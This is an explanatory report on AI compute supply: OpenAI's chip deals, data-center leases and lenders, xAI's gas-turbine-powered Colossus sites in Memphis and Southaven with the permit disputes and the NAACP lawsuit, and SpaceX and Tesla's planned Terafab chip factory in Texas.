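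Broadcom is therefore looking for lenders on OpenAI's behalf. By October it was trying to arrange more than $50 billion, which one person involved expected to cover several gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom, Oracle And SpaceX Tap Private Credit For AI Hardware*. At Anthropic's price, $50 billion would buy only about 1.4 gigawatts. Either OpenAI's systems are much cheaper, or the loans would cover only part of the cost.

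### Four other chip suppliers

OpenAI has also made agreements with four other chip suppliers. Each involves an investment or a loan as well as a purchase.

| Supplier | Size and date | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Letter of intent for 10 GW in September 2025; 5 GW of Vera Rubin capacity announced in February 2026 | Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, after first planning up to $100 billion |
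| AMD | 6 GW, October 2025 | OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it meets targets |
| Cerebras | 750 MW through 2028, January 2026 | OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and received rights to buy its shares |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 2 GW, February 2026 | Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions |

Cerebras makes unusually large inference chips, each the size of a whole wafer. The four agreements total 13.75 gigawatts if Nvidia's share includes only the 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin. Even if OpenAI completed the Broadcom plan, it would get more of its computing from these suppliers than from its own chips. It also still relies heavily on Nvidia for training. Jalapeño is fastest in a 4-bit format, which Tom's Hardware doubts is precise enough for training.

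Using many suppliers makes OpenAI less vulnerable if one of them refuses to supply it, although it has to adapt its software to each type of chip. Nvidia and Amazon would lose part of their investments in OpenAI if they cut it off and it failed. OpenAI also has a reason to keep buying from AMD, because it earns AMD shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. If it switched to another supplier, it would give up the shares it hadn't yet earned.

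### Who owns the Stargate data centers

Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX to build AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI now uses the name for sites with various owners. The best known is a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, where the first buildings began operating in 2025.

| Part of the Abilene site | Who provides it |
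|---|---|
| Land | Lancium, an energy and data center developer |
| Buildings | A joint venture of Crusoe with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Construction loans | JPMorgan, about $9.6 billion |
| Chips | Oracle, which buys them from Nvidia |
| On-site gas plant | Crusoe, about 360 MW |
| Computing service | Oracle, which leases the buildings and rents the computing to OpenAI |

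OpenAI owns none of these, and Oracle leases the buildings. The gas plant, which Crusoe has described mainly as backup, could supply about 30 percent of the campus's maximum demand. The rest would have to come from the grid.

In October, Oracle was discussing a separate company, funded by investors, that would buy chips and lease them to Oracle. If Oracle used those chips for OpenAI, OpenAI would be renting computing from a company that was itself leasing the chips.

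Crusoe's later plans at Abilene show the disadvantage of being a tenant's customer. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the campus, and Crusoe announced its Abilene project for Microsoft the same month. OpenAI kept its computing in the existing buildings but had no claim on the adjacent space.

OpenAI has come closer to controlling its buildings by leasing directly from SB Energy. In January 2026 it agreed to lease a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas. In August it signed 17 leases covering about 8 gigawatts, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank's Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. Nearly all of SB Energy's contracted capacity is planned for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. According to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*, the first phase is 4.25 gigawatts and should open in stages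 between 2028 and 2030, and OpenAI is to lease the finished buildings for 20 years.

SB Energy had no data centers in operature when it filed to sell shares to the public in September, and only 800 megawatts under construction. The Ohio campus would depend on a gas plant that also has to be built. In February, the American and Japanese governments announced a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in the area as part of a trade deal, with SB Energy as its operator. OpenAI's 8 gigawatts of leases therefore cover future data centers and provide no computing power yet.

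OpenAI owns a small stake in its landlord, SB Energy. It invested $500 million in the company in 2026 and received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. By June, the warrants were worth an estimated $5.5 billion. After SB Energy goes public, OpenAI expects to hold less than a tenth of the company, while SoftBank will keep control.

### How lenders and landlords gain leverage

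Lenders have the most influence before construction starts, when they can delay a data center by raising the interest rate or refusing to lend, even if chips and electricity are available. In its discussions about the Jalapeño site, SB Energy faced interest rates in the high teens. At 18 percent, a $1 billion loan costs $180 million a year in interest, three times as much as at 6 percent. SB Energy would presumably try to recover that cost through OpenAI's rent.

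Nvidia has used its own finances to make the Ohio campus easier to fund. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion across nine of the buildings, according to Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026), and it paid $1.5 billion in advance for SB Energy shares. Without that backing, lenders would have to rely mainly on OpenAI, which is losing money and lacks an investment-grade credit rating. SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's backing would help "unlock things like investment-grade financing," according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*.

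The guarantee also gives Nvidia a say in what happens if OpenAI stops paying. Perera explains that the landlord must notify both Nvidia and OpenAI's subsidiary, Vela I Holdings. If Vela fails to pay in time, Nvidia can pay the rent itself to keep the lease in force, but it doesn't have to. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first no earlier than 2028. Even if Nvidia eventually loses chip sales to Jalapeño, it could still influence whether OpenAI keeps its largest data centers.

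Broadcom may gain a similar position. In its October deal for AI racks, reportedly for Anthropic, investors bought the racks and leased them to the developer. If the developer defaults and the racks sell for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease, Broadcom must pay the difference, according to International Business Times' *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop*. For example, if $10 billion of the lease remained and the racks sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the investors would lose the remaining $2.75 billion. Broadcom could also choose to take over the lease.

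Similar terms for OpenAI would carry more risk, because Jalapeño has no other users. Investors who repossess Nvidia GPUs can rent them to almost any AI company. A buyer of Jalapeño racks would need OpenAI's software or have to write its own, although OpenAI says the chip suits language models across the industry. Lenders may therefore charge more to finance Jalapeño.

Most of these investors want to be repaid and have no particular interest in how OpenAI develops its models. They could insist on safety conditions in a loan, but they are more likely to act on a missed payment than on a dangerous model. They also have less leverage once they have spent the money. SB Energy told investors that it was "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as a tenant and shareholder. If it evicted OpenAI, it would have to find new tenants for several gigawatts of data centers, so it would have good reason to renegotiate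 first.

### What a cutoff would do to OpenAI

Nvidia has lost a little bargaining power over OpenAI, mainly because OpenAI can turn to AMD, Amazon and Cerebras as well as its own future chip. Nvidia could still disrupt OpenAI's training by halting deliveries. Over the following year, OpenAI could move some training to AMD's chips and Amazon's Trainium, but its progress would probably slow while engineers adapted the software.

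Broadcom has gained the most. It does much of the design work, buys the memory, supplies the network chips and is seeking financing to pay for them. OpenAI could take its next architecture to another design-service firm, but switching would cost it more than it would cost Google, which already works with MediaTek.

Oracle has more immediate leverage because it controls the servers at Abilene and could in principle cut off OpenAI's access within a day. Doing so would break its contract and lose it one of its largest customers, but nobody could do the same to Google in a data center that Google owns. OpenAI could move some work to Microsoft, Amazon or another cloud company, though replacing a gigawatt of capacity might take more than a year while computing power is scarce.

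Public authorities can stop OpenAI's projects even though OpenAI doesn't apply for the permits itself. Texas regulators have authority over the gas plant at Abilene, and Ohio's Power Siting Board must approve large new power plants in the state. SB Energy has warned investors that local opposition and construction moratoriums could also delay its projects. A refusal in Ohio could delay most of the 8 gigawatts OpenAI has leased but would not affect its existing computing capacity.

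## xAI: gas turbines beside its own data centers

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, owns its main data centers and generates all the electricity for the largest, Colossus 2, from gas turbines just across the state line. OpenAI relies on other companies for its buildings and power. xAI has done far less to develop its own chips and buys its accelerators from Nvidia. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI, though court papers and many reporters still use the old name.

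### Two data centers in Memphis and a power plant in Mississippi

The first data center, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Utilities told Musk's team that connecting its first cluster of GPUs would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI instead brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024, and that September it started the cluster, which used about 130 megawatts. By May 2025 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was supplying 150 megawatts. Cleanview believes a second substation has since raised this to 300 megawatts.

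At its peak, the site had 35 turbines. In satellite images from May 2026, Cleanview counted 12, with a capacity of about 198 megawatts, and 119 large Tesla batteries, which it rates at about 120 megawatts. The batteries help because thousands of GPUs can start or pause at once, changing power demand faster than a turbine can adjust.

Opposition to the turbines in Memphis influenced where xAI put the next ones. In July 2025 the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes the move as "something of an end around." Power lines carry electricity from the site across the state line to Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis.

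| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Their capacity | Computing hardware at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 7 operating | 245 MW | 239 MW |
| December 2025 | At least 27 | 495 MW | 239 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 59 | 1,300 MW | 490 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | 946 MW |

The turbine figures come from Bisnow, Cleanview's satellite count, a lawsuit summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, and state records cited in Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the computing hardware from cooling equipment and company disclosures.

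Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, when it was the largest AI data center in operation. By November an Amazon campus used by Anthropic had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, here roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. The 946-megawatt figure also excludes cooling. With Epoch AI's usual 40 percent allowance for cooling and other losses, Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 megawatts at its peak, leaving around 450 megawatts of turbine capacity spare. A site with no grid connection needs spare capacity to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

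### How trailer-mounted turbines came before the permits

xAI avoided waiting for an air permit or a substation. A company normally needs the permit before it starts building a gas plant, and a large data center normally waits for its utility to build the substation.

1. It took over existing buildings and, in Southaven, a power plant site that still had high-voltage lines.
2. It brought in turbines on trailers, which crews can connect to a gas supply without building a conventional power station.
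3. It ran them under exemptions for temporary equipment. In Memphis the exemption lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In July 2025 Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) treated the Southaven turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" on the grounds that they would stay on trailers, according to The Vanguard USA. It allowed them up to 12 months.
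4. While the turbines ran, xAI applied for permits for permanent ones. In Memphis it also paid for a $35 million substation.
5. At Colossus 1 it then removed the unpermitted turbines as grid power arrived. At Southaven the permanent turbines were late, so MDEQ gave some of the temporary ones five more months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

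xAI did not own all of this equipment. Its main rental partner, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, has committed about 1,140 megawatts of turbines to it, two-thirds of Solaris's order book. SpaceX has since moved toward ownership. Gizmodo reports that in April 2026 it agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, on top of $925 million of turbines it had agreed to buy through 2029.

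Cleanview does not name the gas supplier. It reports that the Colossus 2 building has only a small domestic gas line, which could not feed a power plant. At a typical efficiency for small turbines, generating 1,300 megawatts would burn roughly 300 million cubic feet of gas a day, so the Southaven plant must have a much larger supply.

### How much time private power saved

SpaceX says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, that it started the first cluster at Colossus 1 in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91, compared with a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. xAI started with finished buildings, so the turbines account for only part of the difference. SemiAnalysis estimates that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Cleanview compares xAI's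 four months at Colossus 1 with waits of more than five years for a grid connection, but those waits are in Virginia and the surrounding PJM region, which does not include Memphis.

The local grid is a better comparison for estimating how much time the turbines saved. MLGW was delivering 150 megawatts to Colossus 1 by May 2025, eight months after the first cluster started. That was roughly enough to run the cluster, so the turbines probably saved at most about eight months there. Colossus 2 started in October 2025 and still had no utility power in May 2026, so the turbines saved at least seven months there. It is uncertain how much longer a grid connection would have taken, because xAI had not made a final request for one when MLGW described its plans in May 2025.

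Even a few months are valuable. Gaffney cites Cleanview's estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At 946 megawatts, that would be $9.5 billion to $11.4 billion a year, compared with about $3 billion for the turbines SpaceX agreed to buy.

### The permit for a permanent plant

In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven. Hundreds of people had attended public hearings, and all opposed the project, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality replied that the permit met every legal and technical requirement. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the plant, appealed. The state Permit Board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland's *Mississippi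 Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

None of the 41 turbines was in place in mid-May. By early November xAI had installed eight converted jet engines, according to Tom's Hardware (*Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*). The permit covers eight ProEnergy units of that type, with a combined capacity of about 400 megawatts.

The full plant would produce about 1,240 megawatts, slightly less than Colossus 2 already needs at its estimated peak. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts of computing hardware in early 2027, which would require about 2,140 megawatts including cooling. xAI has ordered five larger turbines, totaling 1,900 megawatts, from Doosan Enerbility. Unless it finds the power elsewhere, xAI will need further permits from Mississippi to run them, which the state could refuse.

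### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act allows private groups to bring "citizen suits" against polluters. In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, announced that it intended to bring one over Colossus 1. xAI later removed 20 of the turbines there and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

The NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines on April 14, 2026. It asked the court to stop them until xAI had permits, and in May it requested an emergency injunction. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. It also argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

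The Justice Department sided with xAI in June and claimed that it could end the case on its own. It argued that a shutdown would threaten national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and for choosing targets. Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that the national security concerns were not relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

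On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's main defense, including all three of the company's own arguments, and found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken a similar position in January, but the Justice Department later backed xAI. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Her ruling did not shut down any turbines. She had still not decided on the injunction in early November, and on November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). MDEQ said the ruling was "not binding upon the agency" because MDEQ was not a party to the case (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*).

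### What the residents and the company say

Noise is the most immediate problem for people in Southaven's Colonial Hills neighborhood. Taylor Logsdon told Gaffney that it keeps her children awake and that her family could not afford to move. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to reduce the noise. Residents have filed a proposed class action, and Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that xAI and SpaceX want the court to throw out several of its claims.

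Residents also worry about asthma, heart disease and cancer. The NAACP estimates that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, though these are potential emissions, not measured ones. Black people make up about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

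The company says its data show that local air "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards," as quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*. It also cites its investment in emission controls, a water recycling plant, and the jobs and taxes it has brought to the area. The American Lung Association has given both counties failing grades for air quality, but this doesn't directly contradict the company, because the association counts days of high pollution while the EPA's limits mostly use averages over several years. Neither measure shows how much pollution the turbines add at the nearest houses.

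xAI's strongest point on permits is that it asked the state and the state told it that it didn't need any. That makes MDEQ partly responsible, though it does not help the people living beside the plant.

### Whether anyone made xAI stop

By early December 2026, no court had ordered xAI to switch off a turbine. The closest any authority had come was MDEQ's July agreement with xAI, which scheduled the removal of all 69 temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027, while xAI installed the permanent plant. The agreement lets xAI keep Colossus 2 running throughout. If the lawsuit lasts beyond July 2027, the court may have little left to decide except penalties.

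Those penalties may not be large enough to change the company's plans. The NAACP is seeking up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about €7.4 million a day. Anthropic alone pays about $41 million a day for computing power at the two Colossus sites.

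MDEQ has also accused the company of starting construction at Southaven without permits to protect nearby water from runoff. SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, which is less than four hours of rent from Anthropic.

The state also has an economic reason to avoid a shutdown. According to Converge Digest, xAI has promised to invest more than $20 billion in Southaven, the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history. In late October, around the time of Brown's second ruling, Musk announced two more data centers there (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

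### Nvidia's chips and SpaceX's money

Colossus 2 runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In an August earnings call, Musk said the company had decided to build only on Nvidia's hardware, according to SpaceX's transcript (2026). Terafab, the chip factory the company plans with Tesla, may eventually reduce this dependence.

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June, and Musk expects it to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. He also wants power plants and cooling to stay well ahead of chip deliveries, because GPUs cost much more than the equipment that supports them. This is sensible, since idle GPUs waste more money than idle turbines. But if the company manages this, its capacity will grow only as fast as Nvidia delivers chips.

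The merger with SpaceX made xAI less dependent on outside lenders. xAI and its social network, X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while SpaceX's satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026 and ended the month with $100 billion in cash and securities. It can pay for a data center without the project-by-project loans that OpenAI's partners need. Some investors still have a financial interest in its equipment because the company has sold AI infrastructure and leased it back.

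SpaceX's new shareholders have little power to restrain Musk. He controls the company through shares with ten votes each, and holders of those shares elect a majority of the board.

### Renting Colossus to competitors

xAI built Colossus to train Grok, but Musk expects Grok training to use only about 10 percent of the company's computing power in the future. Most of the rest will go to running models or to customers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Google signed its own agreement in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, even though it designs its own chips.

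These agreements produced $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.6 billion revenue in the second quarter. Colossus 2 also serves Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion.

The rentals give SpaceX leverage over two of its competitors. They also spread the risk from the Southaven turbines, because an injunction that shut down Colossus 2 would take computing power from Anthropic as well as Grok. The Pentagon has a similar interest in keeping Grok available. A court or regulator considering a shutdown therefore faces objections from more than just xAI.

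### Who could still shut down Colossus

MLGW lost the most leverage. It still supplies Colossus 1 and may eventually supply Colossus 2, but it could not stop xAI from opening either data center by delaying its connection. Solaris, the turbine makers and the gas supplier gained leverage instead. Solaris would have trouble using its leverage because so much of its business depends on xAI. SpaceX is also buying turbines and making turbine blades itself, according to Tom's Hardware, which further weakens Solaris's leverage.

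If the gas supply to Southaven failed, Colossus 2 would shut down as soon as its batteries ran out. Unlike Google's planned Meitner site in Texas, it had no grid connection when Cleanview surveyed it in May. Within a year, xAI could probably restore the gas or obtain some grid power, since MLGW has studied supplying 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts. Colossus 1 could keep much of its computing running on grid power.

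If Nvidia stopped deliveries, both sites would still work the next day. A year later, SpaceX would have added little or no computing power, because it has no chip of its own to install and would have to adapt its software to another supplier's chips. It could take back the capacity it rents to Anthropic after 90 days, which would give Grok more computing power, but SpaceX would lose one of its largest sources of revenue.

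Courts and regulators could still restrict xAI's use of gas turbines. Judge Brown could order the temporary turbines to stop, and MDEQ could reject the permits xAI needs for its next expansion. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department has authority over the permits for Colossus 1's turbines. The federal government could also enforce the Clean Air Act, but it has gone to court to keep the turbines running.

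## Terafab: SpaceX and Tesla's plan for their own chip factory

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all design accelerators that TSMC manufactures, and xAI buys Nvidia's. Only SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to manufacture chips itself. It wants to build a factory in Texas, named Terafab, with Tesla, Elon Musk's car company. Terafab would make processors and memory, package them together and test them. Construction had begun by early December 2026, but the project had not produced a chip.

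### From Austin to Grimes County

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a $20 billion factory on Tesla's campus in Austin. The name refers to its target of a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing hardware a year, measured by the electricity the chips would use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*, Musk put the world's output of AI computing at about 20 gigawatts a year, so Terafab would have to make fifty times as much. He gave no date for reaching the target.

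Intel joined the project on April 7. At the time, the partners planned two factories in Austin, one making chips for Tesla's cars and robots and the other for data centers in orbit, according to Entrepreneur's *Intel Just Signed On to Elon Musk’s Massive AI Chip Project*. SpaceX broke ground on a research facility in Austin the same month. In May it filed plans for a much larger complex in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, and Austin became the site for developing the manufacturing process.

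| Part of the project | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research line, Austin | Work began in April; first machines due to start up in the first half of 2027 |
| Factory, Grimes County | Early construction, with permits still under county review |
| County tax agreement | Signed in June |
| On-site gas plants | Planned |
| License for Intel's process | None announced |
| First test chip, Austin | Target of May or June 2027 |
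| Volume production, Grimes County | Target of the third or fourth quarter of 2028 |

Accounts differ on when construction began at the Grimes County site. Dodge Construction Network counted the first phase as the largest non-residential project started in the United States in October, according to Xataka's *Elon Musk acaba de empezar a construir el edificio más grande*. The Russian article *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) describes late-November photographs of new structures. But *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) gives a construction period of December 1 to the end of 2028. SpaceX had just applied to build a concrete plant. The earlier reports may describe groundwork that preceded the main buildings.

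SpaceX plans to power the complex with its own gas plants rather than the grid, and to take water from the nearby Gibbons Creek Reservoir. The filing describing these plans provoked anger at a public hearing in June, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

### What the cost figures cover

| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | March | The factory first planned for Austin |
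| $55 billion | May | The initial phases in Grimes County |
| Up to $119 billion | May | Every phase in Grimes County |
| $5 billion | June | The minimum SpaceX promised the county it would invest by the end of 2030 |
| $16.8 billion | August | The first phase in Grimes County |
| Over $100 billion | October | Musk's estimate of long-term spending |

The May figures come from a public notice reported in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). The August figure covers only the first phase, so it doesn't mean SpaceX has cut the project.

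SpaceX has signed a commitment to only one of these sums, the $5 billion, and that commitment is weak. The investment newsletter capefearadvisors (2026) found in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that spending $4.5 billion would satisfy the county and that SpaceX can cancel on 30 days' notice. If it cancelled, it would have to repay up to three years of waived property tax, minus what it had already paid the county. Leaving costs about $10 million while the site is nearly empty, but would cost far more after the first phase.

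In exchange for the investment, the county will accept $20 million a year in place of full property tax for 35 years. SpaceX also applied for about $1.66 billion in school tax relief. Jalopnik reported in October that the state had granted it, but Xataka still described the requests as applications in November. Texas has separately promised a $30 million grant. Hinojosa, then the Democratic candidate for governor, accused Governor Abbott of favoring Musk and requested the correspondence between the two men.

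In its tax applications, SpaceX forecasts that the taxable property on the site will be worth $176 million in 2027, $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. In October Musk told Tesla's investors that the project would spend tens of billions of dollars on equipment by early 2028, according to Mynet's *Elon Musk, Terafab için tarih verdi* (2026). Deposits on undelivered machines would not appear in the tax forecast, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the forecast and Musk's estimate. Either Musk has sped up the project since the summer or his estimate was too high. SpaceX and Tesla have not decided how to divide the cost.

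### Which chips Terafab would make

Tesla designs the chips in its cars and robots. Its AI5 chip is for self-driving software and the first Optimus humanoid robots, and AI6 is for robots built in larger numbers. A third design, D3, is for satellites, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026). A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, so Musk wants its chips to run hotter than those on the ground. A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so one that is 10 percent hotter sheds about 46 percent more heat and can be correspondingly smaller.

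None of these chips is meant for training Grok at the Colossus sites. SpaceX told investors in April that it also planned to make its own GPUs, but The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026) gives no date for them. Musk wants a training cluster of 440,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs by the end of June 2027. TechRadar reports that SpaceX expects to keep buying most of its computing hardware from other companies even if Terafab works.

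Samsung and TSMC have more to lose from Terafab at first than Nvidia does. TSMC already makes some of Tesla's chips, and Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make the AI6 chip.

### What a chip factory needs besides money

A chip factory needs a process recipe, which sets the temperature, gases, timing and machine settings for every step. Engineers can't work out the recipe by examining a finished chip. TSMC and Samsung guard their recipes, and capefearadvisors considers Intel the only source of one that SpaceX could run itself. SpaceX and Tesla plan to use Intel's 14A process, but a license from Intel might not be enough, because TSMC holds patents that a 14A factory could infringe. Tom's Hardware points out in *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* that Intel has an agreement with TSMC covering such patents, but Terafab does not.

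The factory also needs machines that few companies make. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines cost about $400 million each, and unofficial reports put the first delivery to Terafab in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but didn't answer directly. If the reported date is right, the Austin line will probably have to make its first test chip with older lithography, because installing one of these machines takes months.

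SpaceX plans to make logic and memory chips and package them in one complex, but it will also have to buy the chemicals this requires, including purified gases and light-sensitive coatings.

The scarcest requirement may be people who have started up such a factory before. In June Tesla hired Gary Jiang as a Terafab director. He had spent 17 years at Intel, where he managed the installation of tools for its 18A process. Tesla has also advertised in Taiwan for engineers with at least five years' experience of advanced processes.

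Memory is a separate problem because chipmakers normally produce it in different factories, and with different processes, from logic chips. Neither Intel nor TSMC makes high-bandwidth memory, and SpaceX and Tesla have not named a partner that does.

### How yield changes the cost of a chip

Yield is the percentage of a wafer's dies that work. If processing a wafer that holds 60 large dies costs $20,000, a 30 percent yield gives 18 working dies at $1,111 each, while a 70 percent yield gives 42 at $476 each.

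A company can therefore lose money by making its own chips even if it avoids paying the foundry's profit margin. If TSMC charged $30,000 for the same wafer and achieved an 80 percent yield, the customer would get 48 good dies at $625 each. SpaceX, spending $20,000 per wafer, would need 32 good dies to match that price, a yield of about 53 percent.

Large chips are harder to make well because each one has more area in which a defect can fall. If *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, engineers often estimate yield as

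*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

With one fatal defect per five square centimeters, the yield is 82 percent for a die of one square centimeter and 20 percent for a die of eight square centimeters, about the size of the largest AI processors. Designers raise the yield by including spare circuits, so a chip with a few faults can still be sold.

Engineers improve yield by finding which step caused each fault and adjusting it. They often start with SRAM because its memory cells form a regular grid, which lets them locate a fault exactly from the cell that failed. Terafab's first test chip will be an SRAM chip. It would show that the Austin line can make working circuits, but not that the main factory can make large processors cheaply.

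Intel's recent experience suggests how long raising yields can take, even for a company with decades of manufacturing experience. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the yield of the 18A process was "horrible" when he took over in March 2025 and had reached 70 percent by November 2026, 20 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.

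Musk expects Terafab to improve chip designs faster because its engineers could make a chip, test it and correct the design without shipping wafers between sites. This would save days of shipping, but most of the delay would remain because processing an advanced wafer takes months.

### Intel's process or TSMC's management

Intel has said only that it will help "refactor silicon fab technology." In its May prospectus, quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), SpaceX described a "general framework" with Tesla and warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. SpaceX's applications to Texas list Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, but not Intel, as the companies leading Terafab.

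Intel also has little experience of manufacturing for others with its newest processes. It signed its first outside customer for 18A only in November 2026, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel plans to start making 14A chips in volume in 2028. Terafab would therefore be learning to run 14A in the same year as Intel itself, and the two might need the same engineers.

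TSMC would bring a process it had already mastered. On October 3 Musk confirmed that the two sides were talking. Tim Culpan, who writes a chip industry newsletter, thought it most likely that TSMC would own and run the factory while SpaceX invested money or guaranteed orders. Alternatively, SpaceX could own most of the factory, and TSMC could provide the process and run it. TSMC has joint ventures in Japan and Germany that resemble the first arrangement, but it has never accepted the second.

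TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed the talks on October 15 and said that TSMC would have to manage the factory. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes this condition as non-negotiable. Musk has since said that Terafab will run the factory itself. Unless one side changes its position, the talks can lead to a separate TSMC factory in Texas or a supply contract, but not to a Terafab using TSMC's process.

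### The timetable compared with other American factories

| Factory | Construction began | First planned production | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first factory) | 2021 | 2024 | Volume production began in late 2024 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 2021 | 2024 | Production began in 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2022 | 2024 | Postponed to 2026 |
| Intel, Ohio (first factory) | 2022 | 2025 | Postponed to 2030 or 2031 |
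| Terafab, first phase | Late 2026 | Second half of 2028 | None |

Musk is allowing about two years from the start of construction to volume production. TSMC needed about three and a half in Arizona, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. If Terafab took as long, it would reach volume production around mid-2030. The delays in Taylor and Ohio came partly from weak demand and a shortage of money, so they are weaker evidence of how fast a determined owner could build.

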